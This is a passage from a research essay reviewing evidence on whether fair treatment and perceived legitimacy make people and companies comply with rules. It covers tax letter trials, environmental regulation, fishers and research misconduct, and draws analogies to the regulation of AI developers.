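| Capitulation | Accepts that the authority is in charge and goes along with it | File every form on time without much interest in its purpose |
| Resistance | Suspects the authority of bullying and wants to curb its power | Challenge an order in court and urge other companies to join in |
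| Disengagement | No longer cares what the authority thinks | Ignore the regulator's letters and stop offering its models in the country |
| Game-playing | Treats the law as something to work around | Train a model with slightly less computing power than the amount that triggers a duty |

People who resist an authority still care how it behaves, so better treatment may win them over. Disengaged people and game-players are more dismissive of the authority. Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, found that fair treatment reduced resistance over time but did not reduce dismissive defiance. A hearing might satisfy a company that goes to court but not one that designs its model to avoid the threshold. This is a problem for AI rules because game-playing takes lawyers and engineers, and AI companies have plenty of both. The same study gives some reason for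 optimism, since fair treatment was associated with self-reported compliance about as strongly among dismissive people as among others.

Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016), in *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*, surveyed 359 tax offenders three times, which gives better evidence about the order of events than a single survey. Offenders who thought the authority had treated them fairly reported more compliance afterwards. Their belief that the authority was legitimate accounted for part of this association, and social identity accounted for a slightly larger part, as the group-value model predicts. Pósch's experiments on policing found no such role for identity, so why fairness matters is still disputed.

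Offenders who thought punishment more likely complied slightly less. Murphy and colleagues call this effect small but counterproductive. However, evasion could raise perceived risk, rather than perceived risk reducing compliance, because someone who keeps evading tax has more reason to worry about getting caught. Researchers can rule this out only by assigning threats at random, as the letter experiments do.

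Murphy and Harris (2007), in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, surveyed 652 tax offenders and found that reoffending was related to whether they had felt stigmatised during enforcement or accepted back into the community. Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, distinguished the legitimacy of an authority from the legitimacy of the laws it enforces. They found that fair treatment was more closely linked to compliance among people who doubted the law's legitimacy. If this holds for AI developers, fair treatment would matter most for rules they think are misguided, and regulators could put less effort into it for rules developers already agree with.

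### Letters that explain, appeal or threaten

A tax office can choose at random who receives which letter and then look up who filed or paid. Wenzel (2006), in *A Letter from the Tax Office*, did this with 2,052 Australian small-business owners who had missed the deadline for a quarterly tax form. They received one of three letters:

- The standard letter said that the form was overdue and warned of penalties.
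- The explanatory letter added reasons, such as what taxes pay for and why the Tax Office needs penalties.
- The considerate letter kept the standard text and added that the Tax Office believed in the taxpayer's honesty and understood that times can be difficult.

About 45.8 per cent of owners filed after the standard letter and 51.4 per cent after the considerate one. The rate after the explanatory letter was about 51 per cent, judging by the odds ratio Wenzel reports, but the improvement over the standard letter was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.074). Together, the two fairer letters did significantly better than the standard one (p = 0.028).

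These records from a real authority are some of the most direct evidence that fair treatment changes behaviour. They do not show whether giving reasons works better than being polite. In a separate study, Wenzel had 199 students rate the letters, and they found the explanatory letter more considerate than the standard one and the considerate letter more informative. Giving people reasons seems to be one way of showing them respect. All three letters also mentioned penalties, so fair treatment was added to a threat rather than replacing it. The owners only had to send in a form, which is much less demanding than paying a disputed debt or delaying a product.

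A more elaborate trial had weaker results. In *Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters*, Wenzel compared nine letters, each sent to 500 late filers, and called the overall evidence "weak and inconsistent". Some of the letters also told taxpayers that they had a right to explanations or to respect. Individuals again filed more often after the explanatory and considerate letters, although both studies concerned late forms from 2001 and may not be independent. Businesses that were not individuals filed slightly less often when the letter both gave reasons and told them they had a right to reasons. The trial excluded large companies, so it offers only a hint that organisations respond to explanations differently from people.

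Many more experiments have tested moral appeals, and the early ones found little effect. In Minnesota in the 1990s, Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod studied two letters that the state sent to tens of thousands of taxpayers. One said that taxes pay for valuable services, and the other said that most people file honestly. Neither had a clear effect on the income people reported. Dong and Sinning note in *Trying to Make a Good First Impression* that most later studies also found that messages without a threat had no effect. For *Tax Compliance and Enforcement in the Pampas* (2013), Castro and Scartascini tested messages on property-tax bills in Argentina. A message that spelled out the interest charges and possible legal action raised compliance by 4 to 5 percentage points, while messages about fairness and public services had no effect on average.

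Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority to test audit threats in an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, published in 2011. Some received a letter saying that the authority would certainly audit their next return, some received a letter giving a 50 per cent chance of an audit, and the rest received no letter. The threats made people report more of the income that only they knew about, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. The threats had no effect on the reporting of wages and other income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, because hardly anyone had been hiding it.

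AI rules involve some information that third parties can report and some that only the developer has. A cloud provider can tell a regulator how much computing power a customer used, so a developer that rents its chips would gain little by lying about it. But only the developer knows what its engineers saw in an internal safety test, so audit threats and willing compliance can both make its reports on such tests more honest.

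*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined 270 estimates from 53 papers on messages sent to taxpayers. In the trials that report a baseline, only about 250 of every 1,000 taxpayers complied without a letter, largely because many trials targeted people who were already late. A neutral reminder would add 27 to that number. Including a moral message in the reminder would add another 14, while including a threat instead would add another 32. The difference between threats and moral messages was statistically significant.

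These figures are less reliable than they look. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers selectively report significant and positive results, and that the effects are strongest soon after the letter arrives. The estimate for moral messages has also changed since the earlier version, *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (2020), which drew on 45 trials and found such messages ineffective on average.

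More importantly, moral messages differ from procedural justice. The meta-analysis sorts most of them into reminders that taxes fund public services, statements that most people pay, and appeals to moral duty. A letter saying that nine out of ten people pay on time does not show that the tax office listens to objections or corrects its mistakes. Wenzel's considerate letter comes closer, but it changed only the tone. One sentence about audits can change what a person expects to happen, but no letter can make an unfair office fair. Antinyan and Asatryan suggest this as one reason why threats did better. The other reason they suggest is that taxpayers care more about money than about morality.

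A threat also works only if the penalty is large enough, and even then it can have unintended effects on people with good advisers. In another part of the Minnesota experiment, the state told 1,724 taxpayers that it would examine their returns closely. People on low and middle incomes reported more tax, but those on high incomes reported less. Slemrod and colleagues suggested that wealthy taxpayers and their advisers treated the return as an opening bid in a negotiation with the auditor. An AI company that expects an inspection might likewise begin with the narrowest account of its model's risks that it can defend.

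### Companies

Most of the letter experiments involve individuals. Of the 270 estimates that Antinyan and Asatryan combined, 65 came from business-only samples, and 16 concerned corporate income tax. Small businesses often just need a reminder. Sinning (2018), in *Nudging Businesses to Pay Their Taxes*, tested a plain letter on more than 4,000 Australian businesses with tax debts and found that it raised the probability of payment by about 25 percentage points, far more than any difference between moral messages and threats. Frontier developers have staff who track deadlines, so reminders would help them less.

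*Deterrence and Moral Persuasion Effects on Corporate Tax Compliance* (2012) is more relevant to AI developers. It reports a trial that randomly assigned 4,395 Israeli corporations to receive a letter with a threat, a letter with a moral appeal, or neither. Neither letter significantly improved compliance, and the companies that received the moral appeal claimed more deductions than before. A company's accountants may have little authority to act on a moral appeal, even if they agree with it.

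Several governments have tried to build relationships with large companies instead of sending them letters. In a cooperative compliance programme, a company tells the tax office about doubtful tax positions before it files its return, and shows that its internal controls catch errors. In return, the tax office answers quickly, audits less and treats the matter as settled. Suppose a manufacturer moves a patent to a subsidiary abroad and is unsure whether it owes $30 million in tax on the transfer. Ordinarily it would take a position, set money aside and wait years for an audit. Under a cooperative programme it asks in advance, and might accept an unfavourable answer because it can then close its accounts.

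The Netherlands started its version, called horizontal monitoring, in 2005 with 20 very large companies, and based it on written agreements that stress trust and transparency. Australia offered large companies annual compliance arrangements, with lighter penalties and fewer audits for those that disclosed their risks. The United Kingdom assigned each large business a contact at the tax authority, rated its risk, and scrutinised low-risk businesses less. All three programmes gave companies several elements of procedural justice, especially a voice and a way to correct mistakes early, and also gave them a financial reason to cooperate.

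Evaluators have found it easier to show that companies like these programmes than that the programmes make them pay more tax. A Dutch government committee under the tax scholar Leo Stevens supported horizontal monitoring in 2012 but found that the tax administration had too little data to show its effect on compliance. In Britain, Judith Freedman and colleagues at Oxford asked large companies about the risk ratings and found little sign that the hope of a better rating had changed their tax planning.

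Comparisons between participants and other companies are hard to interpret because the companies that join may already be more cautious. Suppose that 40 out of 100 large companies are cautious and underpay their tax by 2 per cent, while the other 60 are aggressive and underpay by 10 per cent. If 30 of the cautious companies join a programme that has no effect, the participants will underpay by 2 per cent and the remaining companies by an average of almost 9 per cent. The programme will appear to have cut underpayment by more than three-quarters. Tax offices make this problem worse when they admit only companies with a good record. Following the same companies before and after they join would help, but a company may join because it has already decided to become more careful. A government could learn more by inviting a random half of the eligible companies and comparing all of them, whether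 or not they joined, with the other half.

Frontier developers are more like these large corporate taxpayers than like the late filers in the letter trials. They are few, deal repeatedly with the same officials, can afford expert advice, and have expensive plans that an unexpected ruling can disrupt. A developer might well disclose a worrying test result early if the regulator promised a quick and reliable decision about whether it could release the model. But it would be complying to gain certainty, and would not need to believe that the regulator was entitled to decide.

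The comparison is also limited because an AI regulator can offer companies less certainty in exchange for early disclosure than a tax office can. A tax office can usually work out what a company owes from its accounts and a large body of case law, and it can promise not to reopen the question. AI regulators have far less precedent, and may know less about a model than the company that trained it. If a regulator approved a release and users later found that the model could help someone build a weapon, the regulator could hardly treat the matter as closed.

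## Do companies follow environmental rules because they think them legitimate?

Companies obey environmental rules more often than fines alone would explain. Many still break them, and in 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found "significant noncompliance" at about a quarter of the 6,600 facilities with the largest discharges. But inspections are infrequent and most penalties are small, so a company that weighed only the expected fine against the savings would break the rules much more often. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, list other possible motives, including fear of bad publicity, a sense of duty, and managers' agreement with the aims of the law. Companies may also comply because they believe the regulator has the right to decide, but few researchers have tested this explanation on companies.

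### A survey of environmental managers

Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*. They bought a list of people with environmental responsibilities in American organisations of every size and industry, and invited them to take an online survey in the winter of 2008–09. The letters apparently reached 5,919 people, of whom 717 (about 12 per cent) logged in. Managers who care about environmental rules may have been more likely to respond, although the researchers found no notable differences between respondents and non-respondents on the characteristics they could check.

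Each respondent received up to three short stories about a manager, two involving an offence and one in which the manager did more than the law required. In the offence stories, the manager ignored an agency's order to comply, ignored the labelling rules for hazardous waste, or deliberately released a toxic substance into a waterway at three times the permitted level. In the other story, the manager either kept emissions 40 per cent below the limit or added security around stores of toxic chemicals to guard against terrorism. Other details varied at random, such as whether the firm's sales were falling, whether it had fired someone for a similar act, and whether a supervisor had requested the act.

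Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to do what the manager did. They gave 1,465 usable answers, 879 about offences and 586 about acts beyond compliance. In 38 per cent of the answers about offences, respondents admitted at least a 10 per cent chance of committing the offence.

They also said how far they agreed with some general statements. One, about legitimacy, was that people should obey a law even if it goes against what they think is right. Another, about procedural justice, was that regulators should give people a chance to defend their behaviour. If Tyler's theory holds for companies, people who agreed with such statements should have been less willing to offend and more willing to go beyond the law.

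| Act in the story | Attitudes that predicted the answer | Effect of a supervisor's request |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a compliance order | Three of eight, all making people less willing | More willing |
| Releasing toxins | None of eight | No significant effect |
| Mislabelling hazardous waste | None of eight | More willing |
| Cutting emissions below the limit | None of seven | More willing |
| Adding security around chemicals | One of seven (regulators should hear people out), making people more willing | More willing |

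On the whole, the attitudes made little difference. Of the 38 tests in the table, four were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about two. However, three of the four concerned the compliance order, and two of those were significant at the 1 per cent level, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Respondents who thought people should obey even laws they disagree with were less willing to ignore the order.

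Even this result is fragile, because the analysis of each offence used only about 200 complete responses to estimate the effects of more than 30 variables. Rorie and colleagues advise caution, and some of the other results are strange. For example, respondents were more willing to ignore an order if the company in the story had fired someone for similar behaviour, which could reflect defiance of a harsh employer or just noise in the data.

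Rorie and colleagues suggest that legitimacy matters when a company is dealing directly with a regulator. An order comes from an agency that is already watching the company. Extra security, they say, involves consulting the government, while the other three acts require no contact with officials. If they are right, this would be good news for AI regulators, because a frontier developer discussing a particular model with officials is in much the same position as the company with the order.

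But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They did not vary contact with a regulator while keeping the offence the same, so the effect of contact can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the offences, such as how much harm they do. A manager who refuses to poison a river probably does so to protect the river, whatever they think of the EPA. Ignoring an order does less obvious harm, and respondents were more willing to do it than to commit the other offences. Their views about authority may have mattered for this offence because defying authority was most of what was wrong with it. If so, legitimacy would matter for AI rules whose purpose is hard to see, such as a filing deadline, whether or not the developer has had contact with the regulator.

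A more basic problem is that the survey measured people's general values, not how any regulator had treated them. A manager can come to believe strongly that regulators should hear people out because a regulator once refused to. The study therefore cannot show whether fair treatment makes companies comply.

One of the measures of legitimacy is also ambiguous. Respondents said whether they agreed that people should obey the law as long as it does not go against what they think is right. Rorie and colleagues took agreement as a sign that respondents saw the law as legitimate. But Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, used some of the same survey data and took agreement as a sign that respondents did not fully accept the law's moral authority.

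A supervisor's request was a more consistent predictor than any attitude. It made respondents more willing to do four of the five things, both good and bad. When Rorie and colleagues analysed all the offences together, the request had about as large an effect as the best legitimacy measure (standardised coefficients of 0.53 and −0.54 respectively). The evidence for the request's effect is stronger, however, because the request varied at random from story to story, whereas people who think everyone should obey the law may differ from other people in many ways. A regulator that persuades a company's safety engineer of its authority may therefore achieve little if the engineer's boss wants something else.

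### What managers fear

The prospect of punishment had little effect in the study by Rorie and colleagues. Respondents who thought punishment more likely were no less willing to offend. Those who expected it to be more severe were less willing to release toxins, but no less willing to commit the other offenses.

Simpson and colleagues found stronger effects when they combined part of this sample with managers from the steel and paper industries, giving 237 responses. They used separate scales for formal sanctions against the manager, such as arrest or a lawsuit, and informal ones, such as losing a job or the respect of business associates. The odds that a respondent would consider offending fell by 43 per cent with each step up the formal scale and by 51 per cent with each step up the informal scale. When they analysed the groups separately, formal sanctions had an effect on the steel and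 paper managers and informal sanctions on the rest, which may explain why Rorie and colleagues saw so little deterrence.

Ethics training, hotlines and random audits at the company in the story made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether respondents thought the law was too strict or too lenient. This last result is weak evidence against the theory that legitimacy drives compliance, since people who think a law is too strict might also question the authority behind it.

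### Three licences to operate

Fear of losing other people's respect can affect whole companies as well as their managers. Rorie (2013), in *Testing the Influence of Various "Licenses" in Motivating Corporate Environmental Behavior*, describes a framework that Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton developed in their book *Shades of Green*. A company, on this view, needs three "licences" to operate:

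- The legal licence consists of regulations and their enforcement.
- The social licence consists of what community groups and the wider public will tolerate.
- The economic licence consists of what the company can afford, given the cost of cleaner technology and the demand for cleaner products.

Suppose an AI company wants to release a model that can imitate anyone's voice. The law may allow it, but banks whose customers have lost money to voice fraud may threaten to cancel their contracts with the company. The company could add a watermark to every recording, but investors may object if this doubles the cost of running the model. The banks and the investors each limit what the company can do, and satisfying one may upset the other.

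A company's social licence, which depends on whether the public accepts the company, is easy to confuse with a regulator's perceived legitimacy, which in Tyler's theory depends on whether the company accepts the regulator. A company could follow all of a regulator's rules to keep its customers, while still believing that the regulator has no right to impose them.

Companies under the same pressures often behave differently, and Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton attribute much of this to managers' attitudes. Some managers consider compliance important and look for better ways to achieve it, while others do the minimum. Perceived legitimacy may be one of the attitudes that matter, but a manager can also care about clean rivers and be indifferent to the EPA. Rorie's vignette survey gave the framework mixed support. Her meta-analysis of studies of firms' actual behavior gave some further support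 to the link between outside pressure and offending.

The licences matter more in some industries than in others. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) draws on interviews with managers at 18 chemical plants and 17 electroplating plants in Washington and Ohio. It found that the cumulative effect of years of inspection and enforcement was the main influence on these managers, and that any particular penalty, against their own company or another, mattered much less. It also found that deterrence in any form worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones, and that most of the chemical companies that cared about their reputations went well beyond what the law required.

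*When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) reports a less encouraging result for trucking, where social norms and pressures were not enough to ensure good environmental performance. One plausible reason is that people who live beside a busy road seldom know which company's trucks are polluting their air. In this respect, a small firm that adapts someone else's AI model for a few business customers is more like a truck operator, while a famous AI laboratory is more like a chemical company.

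### News of other companies' penalties

Penalties can also encourage compliance among companies that were never tempted to cheat. Thornton and colleagues chose eight serious cases that the EPA announced in 2000. In one, a vice-president of a Denver electroplating company had let toxic metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings in ten years. The researchers then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas. The response rate was 80 per cent.

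Deterrence theory predicts that companies hear about penalties against others, come to think punishment more likely, and then take more care. The responses supported the first and last steps reasonably well. Only 42 per cent of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, but 89 per cent could recall at least one fine against another company. Sixty-three per cent said that news of a penalty had at some point led them to take action. Usually they had only reviewed their environmental programme, but 32 per cent had installed new equipment.

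The survey did not support the middle part. Respondents who thought detection and a fine more likely were no more likely to have taken action. Respondents in general also had little idea how large the fines were. Of those willing to guess the fine in the case from their industry, 68 per cent guessed about a tenth of the true figure or less. If they were adjusting their behaviour to the expected penalty, they would presumably have wanted to know its size.

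Thornton and colleagues conclude that penalties mainly remind and reassure companies that already intend to comply. Penalties prompt these companies to check for broken equipment or careless staff, and reassure them that their competitors are not getting away with cheating. Suppose one factory spends $2 million on a filter while its rival spends nothing. If the rival is never punished, the first factory has put itself at a disadvantage, and its managers will find the next filter harder to justify. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of people will obey any regulation, 5 per cent will try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent will obey as long as the authorities catch and punish the 5 per cent.

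The evidence for reassurance is indirect, because the interviewers never asked whether a penalty had reassured anyone. Thornton and colleagues inferred reassurance from how respondents talked about offenders, often with contempt, and from the 85 per cent who called the penalty in their industry's case reasonable. Most of the others thought it too lenient. The interviewers also did not inspect the respondents' factories, so respondents may have exaggerated how much they had done.

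If the interpretation is right, deterrence and willing compliance are less separate than they look. A company may comply even when its own expected fine is too small to compel it, but stop if the regulator stops fining others. This conditional willingness also gives companies a reason to care about consistency, an element of procedural justice, because when a regulator overlooks one firm's violations, the others look foolish for complying.

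Thornton and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to newer regulatory systems. The United States had been enforcing its environmental laws seriously for more than 25 years, so most managers took it for granted that serious offenders would be punished. AI developers have had much less time to reach that conclusion, so an early, well-publicised penalty could affect them more.

### Farmers and fishers

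Farms and fishing boats are useful for testing theories of compliance because the owner of the business often makes the decisions. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a sense of duty and other people's expectations influenced Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules as much as calculating costs and benefits did. But a person can feel a duty to follow rules without believing that a particular authority is legitimate.

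Winter and May also found that farmers' knowledge of the rules strongly affected compliance. Legitimacy cannot make a company follow a rule it does not know about, and a start-up may break an AI law because it does not realize that its model has crossed a threshold. Inspectors' behavior had some effect too. A formal manner helped up to a point, but coercion could backfire. An earlier study, *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999), found that municipal agencies' enforcement choices affected compliance more than the style of individual inspectors did. Training inspectors to be courteous may therefore improve compliance less than changing the agency's enforcement choices would.

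*Blue Water Crime* (Kuperan and Sutinen, 1998) measured both legitimacy and deterrence among 318 Malaysian trawler fishermen. The government had banned trawling close to the shore, where the catch was often more valuable. About 75 per cent had broken the ban in the past year. In the state of Terengganu, where an hour of trawling inshore brought in about ten times as much as an hour offshore, the fishermen trawled inshore an average of 102 days a year.

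The difference in earnings strongly predicted who broke the ban, and so did the share of other fishermen whom a respondent believed to be breaking it. The second result fits Bowles's idea that most people's obedience depends on what happens to cheats. The perceived chance of detection and conviction did not predict whether a fisherman ever broke the ban, but fishermen who thought the chance was higher trawled inshore on fewer days.

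Twelve questions measured legitimacy, six about the results of the ban and six about the way the authorities made and enforced it. Fishermen who thought that the ban reduced conflict or benefited everyone were more likely to obey it. Only one of the six questions about process predicted whether they obeyed. Fishermen who agreed that the government was right to impose the ban were, unexpectedly, more likely to break it, perhaps because those who trawl inshore approve of a rule that keeps their competitors away. Kuperan and Sutinen point out that Tyler had found process more important than results. In Malaysia, agreement with the purpose of the rule predicted compliance better than approval of the process, much as moral agreement had predicted it better than felt obligation in Tyler's Chicago study.

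Norwegian fishers' answers fit the theory better. In *Why do fishermen comply with regulations?*, Diekert, Li and colleagues surveyed 253 of them in 2014, about 10 per cent of those invited, and asked for the main reason to obey each of several rules. The most common answer was that "one should follow the law", and few chose fear of punishment. Concern for fish stocks came second, and was especially important for the rules against catching undersized fish and throwing fish back.

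This is close to obeying the law because it is the law, the motive that Schauer considers rare. But it is also the answer that makes the fishers look good, and most of them claimed to break the rules less than average, which can't be true of a representative group. Their sense of duty also had exceptions. About 90 per cent said it was never justifiable to use illegal equipment or fish in a closed area, but more than half thought it sometimes or usually justifiable to misreport their catch. This exception should worry an AI regulator most, because AI transparency laws rely heavily on companies' own reports.

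Diekert and colleagues argue that fishers' belief that they should follow the law needs support from effective enforcement, and that a lack of enforcement might permanently damage the motivation of those who obey it. They also cite two surveys suggesting that duty matters less as fishing becomes more industrial. In a British industrial fishery, motives other than money were relatively unimportant. In Sweden, operators of large, expensive vessels had less confidence than other fishers in sharing management with the authorities, and put their trust in monitoring and punishment. Frontier AI developers, with billions of dollars invested in computing power, are at the industrial end of this range.

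### Inspections, fines and Responsible Care

Unlike surveys of managers and fishers, which depend on what people are willing to admit, pollution records show what their businesses did. Simpson and colleagues review several studies of such records. In Quebec, both inspections and the threat of inspections substantially reduced emissions from pulp and paper mills. Inspections and enforcement also reduced water pollution from American plants and brought plants that broke the rules back into compliance sooner. A study of oil spills found that US Coast Guard inspections prevented some spills, and that the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of penalties. Although one study found little evidence that sanctions under the Clean Water Act stopped companies from reoffending, a broad review by Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack concluded that enforcement deters both the companies it targets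 and others that hear about it.

The size and likelihood of a fine both seem to affect whether companies comply. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports an experiment in which environmental managers at businesses subject to the Clean Water Act chose between hypothetical options. The managers were equally sensitive to increases in the size and likelihood of a fine, as the inequality p × F > G implies. But past penalties and the company's attitudes to environmental protection also affected their choices, so the inequality does not fully explain them.

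This is better evidence for deterrence than anyone has for legitimacy in companies. But it does not rule legitimacy out, because inspectors do more than threaten penalties. An inspector who finds a leaking valve tells the manager, explains the rule, and perhaps listens to an account of what went wrong. Pollution could drop after the visit because of the threat, the information, or the way the inspector treated the manager. To separate the effect of treatment from the others, an agency would have to send courteous inspectors to some plants and brusque ones to others, with the same powers and number of visits, and compare the plants' emissions.

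The American chemical industry tried the opposite approach, with rules that companies wrote for themselves and, at first, no outside audits or penalties for breaking them. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of conduct on safety and pollution.

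Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. For some members, joining appears to have been symbolic compliance that improved their reputation but did not make their factories cleaner.

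The failure of Responsible Care suggests that a voice in the rules is not enough to produce willing compliance, since the industry had as much voice as it could want. It is an imperfect test, because companies may have joined to avoid regulation and may never have accepted the association as an authority. The failure does fit the reassurance theory, because a member that spent money on the codes could not count on anyone to stop its competitors from ignoring them. The association later required members to obtain certification from outside auditors.

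### From persons to organisations

A driver in one of Tyler's surveys forms an opinion of the police, decides whether to speed, and pays any fine. In a company, one person may form an opinion of the regulator, another may decide whether to comply, and a third may pay any fine.

The people who meet a regulator are usually specialists, such as environmental engineers or, in an AI company, policy and safety staff. Thornton and colleagues note that such professionals often have a strong sense of duty about the rules in their field. Fair treatment by the regulator may therefore impress the employees who least needed persuading to comply. These specialists also tend to be the people who answer surveys of companies. Their answers can show that an environmental manager respects the EPA, but showing that the company thinks the regulator legitimate also requires evidence about the people who control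 budgets and deadlines.

Managers have their own reasons for obeying or breaking the rules. Simpson and colleagues found that managers were more willing to offend when they thought it would help their careers, and that informal sanctions then deterred them less. Among respondents who saw no career benefit, the estimated probability of being willing to offend fell from 31 to 6 per cent as fear of such sanctions rose from low to high. Among those who rated the chance of a benefit at five out of ten, it fell only from 47 to 30 per cent. An executive who respects the regulator may still break a rule to launch a product if a promotion depends on it.

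Companies sometimes break rules without their leaders deciding to. According to Thornton and colleagues, many violations occur because employees misunderstand complicated requirements or neglect the company's own policy under pressure from other work. An AI company's board may sincerely accept a rule that the company must report serious incidents within three days, but the company may still break it if the engineer who notices an incident on Friday does not know whom to tell. A board that thinks a rule legitimate must also give employees the training, instructions and time they need to follow it.

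The person who decides may also pay none of the fine. Suppose an AI company would gain $3 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. The fine is $10 million, with a one in two chance of having to pay it, so the expected penalty is $5 million and the company would do better to wait. But the head of the product team will receive a $200,000 bonus for releasing on time, and the shareholders will pay the fine. Unless the early release puts the team leader's job at risk, the fine gives that person no reason to wait. A personal fine of $500,000, with the same chance of having to pay it, would cost the team leader $250,000 on average, which is more than the bonus.

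Simpson and colleagues found some support for this reasoning, since sanctions against individual managers affected their respondents more strongly and consistently than sanctions against the firm. The same reasoning applies to fair treatment. If a regulator explains its decisions only to a company's compliance staff, the executive who chooses the release date may learn only that the tests will take another three weeks. If a rule required this executive to attend the hearing and sign the safety report, the same person would experience the procedure, have the power to comply, and be partly responsible for any failure to do so.

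## Do scientists and lab staff follow rules they consider fair?

In some surveys, scientists who think their employers treat them unfairly admit to more misconduct, but other surveys find no connection. This matters for AI because many safety rules depend on what individual researchers do when nobody is checking. An engineer testing a model for dangerous capabilities decides which results to write down, much as a biologist decides which data points to keep. University scientists also resemble AI researchers more than drivers or fishers do, since they usually understand their work better than the officials who oversee it.

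### Unfair treatment and research misconduct

In 2002 Brian Martinson, Melissa Anderson and Raymond de Vries asked scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) which of a list of questionable acts they had committed in the past three years. They received answers from 1,479 early-career scientists (a response rate of 43 per cent) and 1,768 mid-career scientists (52 per cent). Few admitted to serious offences such as falsifying data. But 51.7 per cent said they had not followed the rules of a grant, 27.5 per cent had kept inadequate records and 15.3 per cent had deleted outlying data points, according to *The Scientist*, a magazine for researchers.

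*Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors* (Martinson et al., 2006) tested whether perceived unfairness is associated with misconduct. It covered distributive justice, meaning whether scientists felt that their rewards matched their efforts, and procedural justice, meaning whether they felt that decisions were made fairly. Scientists who perceived more of either kind of unfairness reported more misbehaviour.

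A second survey had a similar result. Martinson and colleagues sent it to 5,000 biomedical and social scientists at 50 leading American universities in 2006 and 2007, and it also covered treatment by regulatory bodies. In *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity*, they report that scientists who thought their workplace was fair described more good practice and less misconduct.

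Neither survey can show that unfairness causes misconduct, because the causation could run the other way, as it could in the police and tax surveys. For example, a biologist denied promotion for keeping careless records may decide that her department's procedures are unfair. The surveys also rely on self-reports, and a scientist who resents the university may be more willing to admit breaking its rules than an equally careless colleague who is loyal to it.

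The surveys also differ from Tyler's theory because the department that promotes people unfairly did not write the rule against deleting data. Most scientists would accept that rule whatever they thought of their employer. If unfair promotions lead scientists to delete data, the cause is probably resentment or competitive pressure, not a belief that nobody has the right to make rules about data. An engineer at an AI company could likewise accept a safety rule but break it because they feel cheated of a bonus.

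In *Perceptions and predictors of questionable research practices in the biological sciences* (2016), Anita Gordon and Helen Harton found that neither procedural nor distributive justice, in the department or the university, predicted how likely biologists said they were to commit any of six questionable acts. The analysis covered the 429 biologists in a survey of 1,735 academics. Each biologist read a short story about each act, such as changing a study without permission or quietly deleting suspicious data, and estimated the chance of doing the same.

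Respondents' moral judgements predicted much more. The more wrong they and their colleagues would consider an act, the less likely they were to say they would do it, with standardised coefficients between −0.29 and −0.44. The coefficients for expected shame were between −0.16 and −0.34, while those for expected sanctions were close to zero, positive in some stories and negative in others. *Perceptions and predictors of questionable research practices in the social sciences* (Gordon and Harton, 2016) reports that the social scientists answered in much the same way, although among them the prospect of sanctions changed how strongly moral judgement mattered. Gordon's doctoral research on psychologists and sociologists had also found that the effect of sanctions depended on moral judgement in some situations.

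These results are weaker evidence against Martinson's conclusion than they look. Gordon and Harton asked people what they would do in an imaginary case, while Martinson and colleagues asked people what they had done. Gordon and Harton's respondents also rated together how wrong an act was and how likely they were to commit it, which encourages consistent answers, whereas the fairness questions were about their workplace in general. Unfair treatment might also lead to misconduct by making it seem less wrong. If so, comparing people with the same moral view of an act would miss part of the effect of unfair treatment.

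Still, moral agreement was also the best predictor of compliance in Tyler's Chicago study, and it is the only motive that predicts compliance well in both places. For an AI company that wants honest test reports, there is better evidence for explaining the harm a false report could do than for improving promotion procedures.

### Ethics boards and evasion

American universities that do federally funded research on people must have an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves studies before they begin and can demand changes. Researchers often complain that these boards are slow and arbitrary. Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher, psychologists who specialise in research ethics, argue in *The IRB paradox* (2005) that a board that is too zealous in protecting participants can make them less safe, because investigators who feel unjustly treated may deceive the board, which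 will rarely find out.

The argument depends on how many researchers evade review. Suppose 100 researchers each plan a study with a serious flaw. A lenient board that everyone respects reviews all 100 studies and catches 30 flaws. A stricter board catches 40 per cent of the flaws in the studies it reviews. If 30 researchers hide their studies from it, it reviews only 70 and catches 28 flaws. If only ten hide their studies, it catches 36, and the extra strictness is worthwhile.

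Keith-Spiegel and Koocher collected accounts from researchers who had got around their review boards. One gathered most of her data as "regular educational assignments" for her students, then asked the board for permission to use existing data. Another wrote long, boring applications and left out anything the board might object to. A third never applied, according to *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), an interview with Keith-Spiegel. Relias Media's *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* describes a more serious case, in which an investigator lost two appeals, then submitted a paper based on invented data and claimed to have followed the board's requirements.

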